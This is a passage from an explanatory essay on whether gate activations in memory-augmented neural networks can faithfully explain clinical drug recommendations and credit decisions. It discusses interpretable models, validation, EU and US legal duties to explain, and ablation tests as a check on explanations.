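0.8 x 0.9 / (0.8 x 0.9 + 0.2 x 0.3) = 0.92
```

The doctor's confidence rises from 80% to 92%, although the recommendation is no more likely to be right.

The DMNC's gate values are the same for all 300 drugs, so a doctor would see the same reassuring peak at the heart attack whether the network correctly recommended aspirin or wrongly recommended another drug.

A gate plot is most dangerous when it removes a doctor's doubts. For a patient with both heart disease and gastrointestinal bleeding, a low gate at the bleeding may suggest that the network took the bleeding into account and gave it little weight. But the network may have failed to take it into account, or the bleeding may have affected the prediction through another route. Clinicians worry about errors of this kind. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports that 17 of the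 22 health professionals interviewed raised concerns about AI that is wrong but appears confident. One surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question it.

### Interpretable models or better validation

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues that designers should use models that people can follow from the start. She reasons that a separate explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that was would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. She also rejects the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

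A gate is part of the model, not a separate approximation, so Rudin's first argument doesn't apply to it directly. But the gate is only one part of the computation, and interpreting it alone oversimplifies the network. Her second argument is relevant to several of the clinical models. Logistic regression performed nearly as well as Chen and colleagues' attention model, and its coefficients show exactly how each feature affects the score, although correlated features can make them hard to interpret. Her argument is weaker for DeepCare, whose best version scored 79.0% on diabetic readmissions against 71.4% for the best model that ignored the order of events, though that model wasn't interpretable either.

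Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, doubt that explanations can justify decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show where a model found something important, but people have to decide what it was, and they tend to assume it was what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other hospitals, just as doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood because trials have shown that they work.

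*From Algorithm to Bedside*, published in 2026, lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, none of which calls for an explanation of each prediction. The questions cover the decision the tool changes, the patients studied, the definition of the outcome, the comparison, the measured performance, the consequences of errors and who is accountable.

Validation also has limits. It gives average error rates, so a doctor still has to decide whether an unusual patient resembles those in the trial. A model can also do well in validation by using a shortcut that works at all the tested hospitals. Defenders of imperfect explanations reply that these explanations can help developers find such faults, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use. Examining a memory network's attention helped Burns and colleagues work out why the network failed on questions about false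 beliefs, and an experiment with changed labels supported their explanation.

Vogt's thesis contains similar examples. A map of important signal regions suggested that the network had labelled a noisy recording as atrial fibrillation because it detected an irregular rhythm. For another error, Vogt plotted the network's provisional diagnosis over time. The network detected an abnormal rhythm but later switched back to "normal". Its LSTM had to process up to 4,535 steps and may have forgotten the abnormal beats. A developer could test both explanations, for example by moving the abnormal beats closer to the end of the recording.

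Developers should also check whether explanations work equally well for different groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examines a system that rates surgeons' skills and highlights the relevant parts of their videos, and compares those highlights with ones chosen by experts. For needle handling at one hospital, agreement was 0.54 for surgeons operating on prostates in one size group and 0.47 in another. A second hospital had no difference, and a third had the reverse (0.58 against 0.63). Agreement with experts measures plausibility, but the results show that a display that works well at one hospital may work less well at another.

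### Legal duties to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

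Under the words "actually applied", an explanation must be faithful, so an untested gate plot isn't enough. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Gate plots are least able to support this kind of claim, but a company can work out the answer without them by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so it would usually not cover a drug recommendation that a doctor considers independently.

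Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to explanation for people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and emergency triage. Software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under a different annex, so Article 86 would not cover a DMNC that is high-risk only for that reason.

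Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for Annex III systems to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal changes the dates for parts of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also defines which systems are high-risk, so a delay there could affect what Article 86 covers in practice. The current consolidated text will show whether any of these dates have changed.

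US law is more specific about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Telling the applicant that their score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

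A lender that took its reasons for refusing applicants from the highest write gates could easily break this rule. Suppose a network reads an applicant's history and writes "ten years with the same employer" with a gate of 0.9 and "missed two payments" with a gate of 0.4. The long employment may have raised the applicant's score while the missed payments lowered it. A letter that gave employment history as the main reason for refusal would then be false, even if the gate accurately measured how much the network stored.

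### Where a gate plot is useful

A gate plot needs no prior validation when it is used to suggest a test. Developers of a drug-recommendation network might notice that the gate opens widely at a code for a particular ward. They could then delete or replace that code in several hundred records, which takes little time, and see whether the recommendations change. If so, the network may have learned the ward's prescribing habits instead of the patients' needs.

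Medical researchers can use plots of the gate to generate hypotheses, but each one needs two tests. If the gate consistently opens at a rare procedure, deleting that procedure from the records shows whether the network depends on it. Finding out whether the procedure affects patients requires clinical data, because the network may only have learned that sicker patients tend to have it.

Patients and applicants usually can't run the network to check an explanation of a decision about them, so the organisation has to test the explanation before giving it.

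| Use of the gate plot | What has to come first |
|---|---|
| Looking for errors in the network | Nothing, but a test has to follow |
| Suggesting a medical hypothesis | Nothing, but tests on the network and on clinical data have to follow |
| Helping a doctor decide whether to trust a recommendation | Evidence that the plot is faithful, and a trial that includes wrong recommendations |
| Telling a patient or an applicant why | A test on that person's own record, including whether each factor counted for or against them |

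For the last use, the result of the test is a better explanation than the plot. A doctor could tell a patient that the network's probability for aspirin falls from 80% to 45% when the heart attack is removed from the record. The patient can understand this, and someone else can check it by running the network again.
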